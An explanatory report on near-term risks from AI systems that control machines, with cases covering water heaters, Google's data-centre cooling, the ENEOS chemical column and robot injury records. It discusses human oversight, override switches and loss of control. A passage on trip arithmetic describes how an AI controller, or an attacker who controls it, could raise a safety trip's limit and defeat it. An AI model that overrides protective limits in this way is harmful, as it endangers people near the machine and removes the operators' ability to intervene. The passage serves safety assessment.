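# AI systems that control machines: judging the near-term risks from current deployments

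## What it means for an AI system to control a machine

An AI system controls a machine when the outputs of a learned model determine what the machine does, either directly or through other control software. Such a model is an *AI controller*. AI controllers now operate driverless taxis, adjust equipment in chemical plants and cooling systems, move robots among workers, and guide weapons. Most do one kind of job. A wrong output from an AI controller, unlike one from a chatbot, moves a physical object, which may be heavy or hot.

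Judging whether each such system is a concrete near-term risk to people requires some vocabulary from control engineering and safety engineering. The example of an electric water heater is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

### The control loop

A water heater keeps a tank of water near a target temperature, called the *setpoint*. A sensor measures the water's temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and switches the heating element on or off. The element is the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world. As the water warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this *closed-loop control*, in which the system repeatedly measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action.

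The controller in an ordinary water heater is a fixed rule. As *Reimagining Demand-Side Management with Mean Field Learning* (2023) describes it, the heater runs at full power until the water passes an upper limit, then stays off until the water cools to a lower limit. An inspector who knows the two limits and whether the heater is currently on can work out what it will do at any temperature.

Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater*, replaced the fixed rule with a learned one. They fitted a standard heater with eight temperature sensors and a relay that a computer could switch, and supplied the computer with the next day's electricity prices. The program on the computer used reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its choices from records of past actions and their costs. Its central quantity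 is Q(x, u), the cost to expect from taking action u (on or off) in state x and acting as cheaply as possible afterwards:

Q(x, u) = expected value of [ c + min Q(x′, u′) ]

Here c is the cost of electricity in the present step, x′ is the state the tank reaches next, and the minimum runs over the two actions available there. The program learns Q from its stored records, starting with Q at zero. For each record, it adds the cost of that step to the lowest current estimate for the state that followed, and it then fits a statistical model to the results. Each further pass extends the look-ahead by one step. For the first ten days, the program also chose actions partly at random to collect records. Over 40 days it cut the cost of electricity by 15% compared with the thermostat, or by 28% excluding those first ten days.

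Unlike a thermostat, this controller has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Its inputs are the day of the week, the quarter-hour of the day and eight temperatures. Even if each sensor could show only 40 different readings, there would be about 4.4 quadrillion combinations (7 × 96 × 40⁸). Many of those are physically impossible, since hot water collects at the top of a tank, but far too many remain to try one at a time. Testers can instead sample cases and estimate an error rate. The program also re-estimated Q every day, so a test of Tuesday's controller is only indirect evidence about Wednesday's. Many AI controllers stay fixed after training, which removes the daily changes but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

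Industrial operators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other government agencies, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes at sites such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies warn that a model can lose accuracy as the process diverges from the model's training data, and that engineers may struggle to diagnose an error when they cannot tell how the model reached its output.

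### Limits outside the AI

Ruelens and colleagues placed a backup controller between their program and the heating element. When the stored heat fell to a lower bound, the controller ran the element at full power regardless of the program's choice. When the heat reached an upper bound, the controller switched the element off. The program's choice took effect only between the bounds.

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces it to a 2001 article by Sha. In this design, an unverified high-performance component may act only while a simpler, verified one supervises it and takes over near the edge of the safe range. The simpler component is a form of *independent protection*, meaning a separate device or program that stops the machine at a fixed limit whatever the AI commands. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement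 Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives another example from a home heating trial in occupied housing, where a fixed layer of software blocked every setpoint below 17 °C.

Whether a backup is independent needs checking. In Ruelens and colleagues' rule, the backup controller calculates the stored heat from the same temperature readings that feed the learned program, so a sensor stuck at a low value would corrupt both. A mechanical cut-out with its own sensing element would not share the fault. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that affects both a machine and its protection, or many machines at once. De Somer, Soares and colleagues (2017), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of Domestic Hot Water Buffers*, ran a single algorithm in six Dutch houses, so a mistake in it would have been present in all six. According to *GURU*, operating experience in nuclear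 plants suggests that software faults common to every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern, and the established defence is to use differently designed systems side by side.

The Dutch trial also shows a gentler way to restrict an AI controller. The program could delay heating, start a heating cycle, or set the target temperature, but only between 45 and 55 °C. It never switched the heat pump's components itself. Within those limits, it raised the share of the houses' solar power that went into hot water from 6.25% to 16.94%.

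Such limits form part of a system's *operating domain*, the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which it is approved to act by itself. The Dutch heaters' domain was one design of 200-litre tank and a narrow temperature range. A robotaxi's domain is a set of streets and driving conditions. A system has *narrow autonomy* if it does one kind of task inside a fixed operating domain without a person approving each action.

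### Four degrees of authority

The same wrong output from an AI system can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what has to happen before the machine moves. In most cases, the system has one of four degrees of authority over the machine.

| Degree of authority | What the person does | In the case of a water heater |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and acts, with a recommendation from the AI | A display suggests heating at 3 a.m. and the householder sets the switch |
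| Action after approval (*human in the loop*) | Must approve an action before it happens | The heater waits for a tap on a phone |
| Action under watch (*human on the loop*) | Watches and can intervene, but the system does not wait | A technician sees the temperatures live and can cut the power |
| Action with nobody watching | Nothing, in routine running | The household finds out when the water is wrong |

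Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat the distinction between the two middle rows as crucial. A system with a human in the loop needs approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless somebody stops it. They accept fully automatic operation for jobs where people are too slow, such as balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, provided that safeguards assure safety. One installation may combine several degrees of autonomy, for example by making routine adjustments automatically but requiring a person to approve a restart after a failure. CISA is more cautious about industrial plants and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

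*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The labels describe who is supposed to do what, but practice can differ. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades software agents by the role left to the user, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the level where the user approves actions. For example, the Dutch heater program chose an action every five minutes, or 288 times a day in each house. A householder who had to approve every action would soon start doing so without looking.

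### Hazard, exposure and risk

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, scalding water in the pipe is a hazard, and a burned hand is the harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes hazards inside a system from losses in the real world. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, hours worked or days of hot-water use. *Risk* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

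As an invented example, suppose a fault overheats the water in a given house on one day in 10,000, and one overheating in ten burns somebody. That would mean a burn about once in 274 years in any one house, and 3,650 burns a year across a million such houses. A cut-out that fails once in 1,000 times would reduce the yearly total to about four, provided it fails independently of whatever caused the overheating. If the cause is a bad sensor that the cut-out also relies on, the cut-out may prevent hardly any burns.

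If the fault instead strikes all million houses on the same day, once in 10,000 days, the average is still 3,650 burns a year, but 100,000 burns happen in one day about once in 27 years. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same result in both cases, although the second would overwhelm hospitals and could easily be absent from ten years of records. Shared software therefore needs separate attention, regardless of the average.

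A risk is *concrete* when the mechanism of harm is known and somebody has observed the harm or can estimate it. It is *near-term* when the system that poses it is in use now or will be within a few years. A grave danger that fails both tests can still deserve study, but it requires a different kind of evidence.

### Ordinary machine safety, or something new

Many safety engineers would say that AI controllers, including the one in the learned water heater, raise ordinary machine-safety problems with known remedies. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) summarises the procedure that European rules already require for machinery. Developers identify the situations that could injure or kill someone and assess how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous situations, they must also use further methods to guard against design errors and show that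 the probability of random component faults is below the permitted maximum. An AI controller can fit into this procedure if a conventional device performs the safety function. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports this view with some history. Conventional hardware and software have long misbehaved in seemingly magical ways. The paper argues that the change came when people began to see machine learning as an entirely new form of software engineering, and many stopped writing down requirements. It also describes early factory automation, when owners and machine designers blamed injuries on misuse by workers.

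The opposing view is that learned control, shared software and growing authority together create a new kind of risk. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They judged the rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient, partly because high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of safety testing. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson make the sharpest case, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares a water heater with a kitchen robot. The heater is dangerous above a certain temperature, but no such number defines when a robot is dangerous in a kitchen with a child. There are too many possible situations to specify, and any written definition of safe behaviour may have gaps that nobody can list beforehand. They say existing standards cover only immediate harm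 on impact, which would not include a robot handing a toddler a knife. They add that physical harm is often irreversible and that shutting down a fleet may mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. The three are founding a research organisation to work on this problem, so they have a stake in its being new, but the kitchen example does not depend on that.

The two camps disagree less than these statements suggest. Perlo and colleagues concede that researchers have studied robot safety for decades. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says that conventional safety standards have failed to address the particular features of learned software, then describes work that adapts those standards. Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional hazard analysis works best when behaviour is predictable and accidents are caused by a broken part, and that AI meets neither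 condition. Yet their proposal is based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique that safety-critical industries have used for decades.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone can define a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe states and enforce it with something other than the AI. This is possible for the water heater, where the ordinary remedies seem sufficient, but at best partly possible for a general household robot. Because the answer depends on the deployment, a general argument about AI is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

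### Loss of control

*Loss of control* is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for general-purpose AI systems, such as those built on large language models, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature. Safety engineers also use the phrase for far more common events. In the framework that Barrett and colleagues adopt, people have lost control whenever a system leaves its safe bounds, so an overheating tank would qualify. An AI controller with narrow autonomy can injure or kill people without coming close to the loss of control hypothesised in the AI literature.

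### The questions to ask of each deployment

Five questions, in this order, lead to a judgement. The Dutch heaters show what an answer looks like.

1. What may the AI command? In the Dutch houses, a target temperature between 45 and 55 °C and the start of a heating cycle.
2. What protects the people within reach if a command is wrong? A backup controller starts the heating when the stored heat runs too low. Protection against scalding depends on whether anything enforces the 55 °C ceiling separately from the program.
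3. How much harm does the record show, for how much exposure, and how does that compare with the *human baseline*, the rate of harm when people do the same work in comparable conditions? Six houses over four months are too little exposure to reveal a rare fault. For a heater the fair comparison is the old thermostat.
4. When a fault comes to light, does somebody fix it in every copy? A single algorithm makes that quick, and a faulty correction would spread just as quickly.
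5. Does human supervision work in the time available? Nobody could usefully approve 288 choices a day, so supervision would have to mean an alarm and a person who responds to it.

The third question needs a different version for weapons, because they are meant to cause harm. The first question is harder to answer for general-purpose models that operate machines, because there may be no fixed list of the commands they can send.

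## Finding out what the AI may command: chemical plants and cooling systems

To establish what an AI controller may do, an assessor needs to know which quantities it can change, within what bounds and how often, and what can overrule it. The system's label is an unreliable guide to this. For example, one cooling program described below sends the building "recommendations" that the building's software carries out automatically.

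It also matters which equipment receives the AI's commands. Simple controllers run most industrial equipment. The most common kind, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, moves a valve or changes a motor's speed according to the gap between a measurement and its target, called the setpoint, as well as how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. An AI controller has more direct authority if it replaces the PID controller and sends valve positions itself than if it only sends setpoints for the PID controller to follow. Plants also have protective devices alongside the control equipment. An *interlock* blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, and a *trip* shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

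### Google's data centres: from advice to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that only made recommendations, which staff could choose whether to follow. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to screen out recommendations that would take the building past its operating limits. In a test at one working data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%, and the PUE overhead, the part above the computers' own use, fell by 15%. In a hypothetical building with a PUE of 1.2, a 15% cut in overhead would lower total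 energy use by 2.5%.

Two years later Google removed the approval step. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, wrote that operators had found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand. The new system read the sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre, where local software checked it and carried it out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself", while Gamble and Gao stressed that expert operators supervised it. Both descriptions are fair. This was human-on-the-loop control, meaning the system acted without staff approval, but staff could leave AI mode at any time.

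Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, and these differ a good deal in how far they depend on the AI:

- The program estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence. This is no help when it is confident and wrong.
- Two separate checks compare each action with fixed limits, once in the AI's own software and once in the local control system.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety limits.
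- After a violation, the system moves automatically to a neutral state.
- A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during that move.
- The cloud-based program and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules can take over the cooling.
- A human command supersedes any action by the AI.

Only the local check, the conventional rules and the human override are clearly outside the AI program. Gamble and Gao do not give numerical limits or say whether the local check has its own sensors.

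They reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. This is lower than the 40% reported in 2016, but they measured the later figure differently, as energy per unit of cooling compared with the site's history. The two figures therefore don't show that advice worked better than control. Google had also narrowed the range within which the system could optimise, giving up some savings for safety. It planned to widen that range as the technology matured, so a finding about an AI controller's authority should say when it applied.

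### Twelve commands in a commercial building

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists the commands an AI program could issue, which is information an assessor would want. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In these plants, large refrigeration machines called chillers cool water that circulates through the buildings, and outdoor towers release the heat. At one site the program could issue twelve commands.

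| Command | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature at each of three chillers (three commands) | 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) |
| Chilled-water temperature when cold outside air does the cooling ("free cooling") | 42 to 52 °F (6 to 11 °C) |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40 to 100 °F (4 to 38 °C) |
| Flow of water that carries heat to the towers | 700 to 5,400 US gallons a minute |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water pipes | 12.5 to 20 psi |
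| Number of chillers in use, for ordinary and for free cooling (two commands) | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers and of each of two kinds of pump (three commands) | 1 to 3 |

Hand-written rules, not the learned model, chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours and the model looked only 15 minutes ahead. The model chose most of the rest, every five minutes. In each cycle the program drew up about 100,000 combinations of commands that satisfied 59 fixed constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use that would follow from each combination, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supply. For a measurement with an upper limit *u*, the program kept a combination only if

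μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they disagree. It usually picked the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cycles it deliberately tried something promising but uncertain, in order to learn from the result.

The 59 constraints on commands offer stronger assurance than the 24 limits, which depend on how the physical plant responds. The program can refuse to send any command above 52 °F, so the constraints on commands always hold as long as the software works. But it must rely on the learned model to predict whether the water will stay below its limit. Luo and colleagues say the system satisfies those limits if the prediction model is correct. Such a safeguard cannot count as independent protection, because it fails together with the AI.

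The building management system provided protection from outside the model. It had its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. By default it followed a conventional rule-based controller, and it accepted the AI's recommendations only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. DeepMind's team and Trane could also each turn the AI off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

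Writing the limits down was hard. The building managers had never had to state them so exactly, and some of their constraints conflicted, leaving the AI with no permissible action. Other constraints ruled out actions that the conventional controller was already taking, so the researchers and Trane relaxed them. An assessor who read the list only on the first day would have had an outdated version by the end.

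The savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed complex. The researchers measured them by alternating daily between the AI and the conventional controller for three months, excluding the two hours after each changeover, and comparing hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. All of them worked for the companies involved, but they published their method, so others can criticise it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result as two field experiments but notes that it falls short of a lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could have been predictive control, in which a program uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar. The distinction matters little here, because a learned model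 set the equipment in either case.

### Two valves on a distillation column

At the chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller has more direct authority over something more dangerous. The plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber. A distillation column purifies the butadiene by separating substances according to their boiling points, which are close together here. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level while waste heat replaces as much steam as possible, and rain or snow can upset the balance. Conventional automation had failed to maintain it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

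Yokogawa, which supplies the plant's control system, announced that a reinforcement-learning program had operated those valves for 35 days in January and February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The program set the valves directly, with no PID controller in between. The companies had first trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then compared its choices with past operating records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with those choices. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. The program began acting without approval only after that.

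Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS had adopted the program for regular use after almost a year of testing. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. He said that rules limit the settings the program can send, the plant's earlier alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can return to conventional control.

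The AI may move two valves on one column, within rule-based limits. The published accounts do not give those limits. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff mention a range of 5% either side of the target level, but that describes how steady the liquid stays, not how far the valves may move. The same interviews cast some doubt on the override. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it, but evidently weren't sure they were allowed to. An assessor should ask who may use the override switch at night without calling anyone for permission.

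Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The best-known figure, a 40% cut in steam, compares the program with earlier manual control and covers the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level. The companies do not describe alternating between the two methods, as was done in the Luo experiments. Their accounts of the software also differ. In its 2023 release, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, which it presents as a sign of robustness. The later interviews describe a new version that began running in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if the program has changed, the four-year record covers more than one controller, and the 35-day trial tested an earlier one.

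### What runs in closed loop now

ENEOS's column is only one documented case of an AI controller in routine industrial service in 2026. December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies describes typical uses across industry at each layer of a plant. Near the machinery, learned models mostly predict failures, detect anomalies or advise operators. Some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Large language models usually run further from the machinery, on the business network, often using data exported from the plant.

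Sharma and Pursiainen judge fully automatic load balancing acceptable in power grids, but that judgement doesn't show how many grids have given such control to a learned model. Grid operators have long used fast automatic equipment with no learned component, so a system described as "automatic" may not contain one. Claims about nuclear sites need the same caution, because a brochure could use "AI in operations" for both a program that predicts a pump's wear and one that sets its speed. Without a list of the commands the AI may give at a named site and the limits on them, such a claim should be classed with the vendor's claims.

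Plant owners who never decided to install an AI controller may still need to check for one, because it can come inside a purchased device. CISA warns that some industrial equipment now contains AI that may need an internet connection to work, and it expects devices with AI functions that can change how equipment is controlled. It advises owners to keep an inventory of AI components, require suppliers by contract to disclose AI features, and keep the ability to disable those features.

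### The arithmetic of independent protection

At Yokkaichi the main reason for confidence is the protection that was there before the AI. Its value can be worked out with an invented example. Suppose a vessel has a high-temperature trip. A *demand* is an occasion on which the temperature reaches the limit and the trip has to act. The yearly rate of accidents is then

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on a demand

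If the trip fails on one demand in 100, and demands come once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. If an AI controller then takes over and causes one demand a year, the rate rises to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or one accident in 100 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. A hundred such vessels would together have one accident a year on average.

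This deterioration would not be obvious from day to day, because the trip would still work 99 times out of 100. Protection therefore depends both on the trip being independent of the AI and on how often the AI makes the trip necessary. An AI controller that keeps the process steadier than people did would need the trip less often and make the plant safer, as Yokogawa says has happened at ENEOS. The number of trips and alarms before and after the change would show whether it has, but the published accounts do not include these figures.

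### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying by 1 in 100 in the formula is valid only if the trip is as likely to work when the AI causes the demand as when something else does. Two arrangements break that condition.

Plant software may hold a safety trip's limit as an ordinary number, which an AI controller with broad permission to write settings could raise. If the faulty output that overheats the vessel also raises the limit, the trip is certain to fail when it is needed. One such fault a year then means one accident a year, however reliable the trip was on the test bench. An attacker who gained control of the AI could do the same on purpose. The remedy is a trip whose setting the AI cannot change, such as a separate device with no connection that lets the AI write to it.

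In the other, the AI and the trip read the same sensor, like the learned water heater and its backup controller. Suppose one AI-caused demand in ten arises because that sensor reads low, so that the trip fails as well. The probability that the trip fails on a demand is now

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

and with one demand a year there is an accident about every nine years instead of every 100. Buying a trip ten times as reliable would barely help. The probability would fall to 0.101, or one accident in about ten years, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from the shared sensor. A second sensor for the trip, preferably of a different type, would do far more.

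In the cooling experiments, Luo and colleagues report that the upper limit for the chilled water was 45 °F, as measured by a master sensor in the common pipe. A sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher. The program learned from experience to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading up to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. The researchers present this as a success, and it was one if the master sensor was right. If that sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was really at 47 °F while every check against the sensor showed compliance. This hardly matters in an office building, but any program that saves money by running close to a limit will run close to the limit as measured, including any error in the measurement. A shared sensor may therefore be a worse weakness under an optimising AI than under a cautious operator.

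### Guidance and standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) separates three uses of AI that are easy to confuse in a plant. AI may be part of a safety function, such as deciding when to trip. It may control the equipment while conventional safety functions protect people from it. Or engineers may use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI. ENEOS's column is the second kind of use, where the calculation above applies directly. If AI decides when to trip, someone has to show how often the learned component fails on demand. The difficulties of testing a learned controller then apply to the safety function itself, where they do the most harm.

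ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, deals with whether people can control an AI system. In Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, it emphasises that people should be able to observe the system's state, that control should be able to pass from the AI to someone else, that the system should respond suitably to uncertainty, and that somebody should verify all this. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor and interrupt the system and it can hand over control in time. The telephone calls at Yokkaichi would be useful material for verifying these properties.

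CISA's guidance advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI control, and to plan for the new ways in which a system with AI can fail, including how to bypass the AI. Owners should also test on non-production equipment first, and send data out of the plant network without giving the AI a permanent route back in. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

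The agencies' advice to limit active control without a human in the loop is hard to reconcile with the cases above, which all ended with a program acting on its own. In two of them, the benefit came partly from sparing operators repetitive work. Approving a command every five minutes would be as impractical here as for the Dutch water heaters. CISA allows a compromise by suggesting safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state as points at which a person must step in. On that reading, a program can make routine moves within narrow limits, and a person approves the exceptions. This seems workable for a column with two valves, but it would be harder for a program with many interacting commands, because commands that each look routine may be harmful in combination.

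The agencies state that all of this advice is voluntary. They also note that current international technical standards for AI mainly cover office-style computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

### What accident records could reveal

An absence of published accidents would be weak evidence of safety, partly because nobody has to publish much. CISA points owners towards voluntary sharing of information about AI cybersecurity incidents. The EU's AI Act provides for mandatory incident reports on high-risk systems, which, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, include AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A program that saves steam in a rubber-materials plant may not count as high-risk. A large explosion would become public anyway, but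 investigators might never connect it with the AI. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. If a plant has not done this, its records may not distinguish a valve movement by the AI from any other.

The rarity of accidents is the greater obstacle. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of none in *T* years is e^(−rT). The vessel with one accident in 1,000 years has a 99.6% chance of four clean years. After the AI has made it ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 96%. Four years without an accident, roughly what ENEOS reports for its column, is therefore too short a record to distinguish the two cases. A company would need about 300 years of accident-free operation, on one vessel or spread over many, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100 years.

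Demands on the trip are far more informative. At the old rate of one in ten years, the vessel would have a 67% chance of going four years without one. At the AI's rate of one a year, the chance would be about 2%. Plants can log every trip, every interlock that blocks an action and every return to conventional control, so the owner of an AI-controlled plant could know within a few years whether the AI was reducing the safety margin. For early warning, regulators and insurers would learn more from those counts than from a list of accidents.

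## Checking what protects people within reach: factory robots, humanoids and mine trucks

Unlike a chemical vessel, robots and trucks move, and so do the people around them, so an assessor has to know where people can be as well as what the machine may do. A site can protect people by keeping them out of the machine's reach, by stopping the machine as they approach, or by limiting how hard it can hit them. The accident record shows where these protections have failed.

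### What the victims were doing

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths over 26 years. Layne, of NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile ones for seven.

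In 24 cases somebody was maintaining the robot at the time. Where the description named the task, it was usually freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Individual NIOSH investigations show the same pattern. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was pulling debris from it. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools left after maintenance, when the moulding machine began its next automatic cycle. In the first US robot death, in 1979, the robot kept running for half an hour before anyone found the body.

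The total of 41 is uncertain. The census has no separate code for robots, and IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* mentions an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The two counts may define robots differently, since Layne notes that no clear definition exists. There is also no measure of exposure. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but worldwide installations are a poor substitute for hours worked beside robots in the United States.

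Severe injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in reports to the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

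None of these counts shows how many of the robots used learned control, and the number could be zero. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and Murashov and colleagues observe that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. The record is therefore good evidence of what happens when people enter the reach of a powerful machine, but it reveals almost nothing about errors by AI controllers. It is still useful for judging a robot with learned control, because people will also have to enter that robot's reach to clear jams and clean it.

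### Fences and locked switches

A fence works regardless of how the robot chooses its movements. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026), which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for such guards. A fixed guard must require a tool to open. A movable guard, such as a gate, needs an interlock that prevents the machine from starting while the gate is open and stops it if someone opens the gate. If a person could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Emergency stop buttons may back up these measures but may not replace them.

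Fences are less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. This was probably true of the barrier in an early robot-related death described by the CDC (1985), the US public health agency. Nobody at the plant had recognised that the back of the moving robot could trap a person against a fixed pole inside its area.

*Lockout* protects workers during maintenance. The worker cuts the power and puts a personal lock on the switch, so that neither a colleague nor a program can restart the machine. Layne recommends complete power shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on traditional robots. Lockout doesn't depend on the AI, but people have to use it every time, and a robot that jams ten times a shift gives its operators a strong reason to skip it. The number of times workers enter the robot's area each week is therefore worth recording, much like the number of demands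 on a plant's safety trip. A new AI controller that causes more jams raises the risk even if it never makes a dangerous movement.

### Keeping a safe distance

Where people and robots share a floor without a fence, sensors can measure the gap between them and slow or stop the robot when the gap becomes too small. Engineers call this *speed-and-separation monitoring*. The smallest safe gap follows from how far the person and the robot can travel towards each other before the robot is at rest:

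S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes begin to act, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C is a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched arm.

In this invented example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot approaching at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 m as it brakes. The margin is 0.2 m. The table shows this case and two variations.

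| Case | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking | Margin | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Detection half a second slower | 1.44 m | 0.60 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 2.39 m |
| Robot twice as fast, same brakes | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

The half-second delay adds 1.3 m, because the two close on each other at 2.6 m/s. A learned vision system could easily introduce such a delay. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software needs five more than usual to recognise a crouching worker, recognition takes half a second longer. The calculation therefore has to use the longest credible delay, which a demonstration with people walking upright in good light won't reveal. If the software never recognises the person, no distance is large enough.

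Doubling the robot's speed nearly doubles the gap. If the AI controller can choose the speed, something outside it has to enforce the maximum that the calculation assumes. The sensing also has to be fine enough to prevent the injuries that occur. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, because a system that recognises a whole person may still miss a hand reaching into the robot's path.

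### Limiting the force of contact

Some robots may touch people, provided that the contact cannot injure them. The force of a collision can be estimated by treating the body part as a spring. If *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *v* the speed of impact, then at the moment of greatest compression *x* all the energy of the collision is in the spring:

½ μ v² = ½ k x², so the peak force is F = k x = v √(μk)

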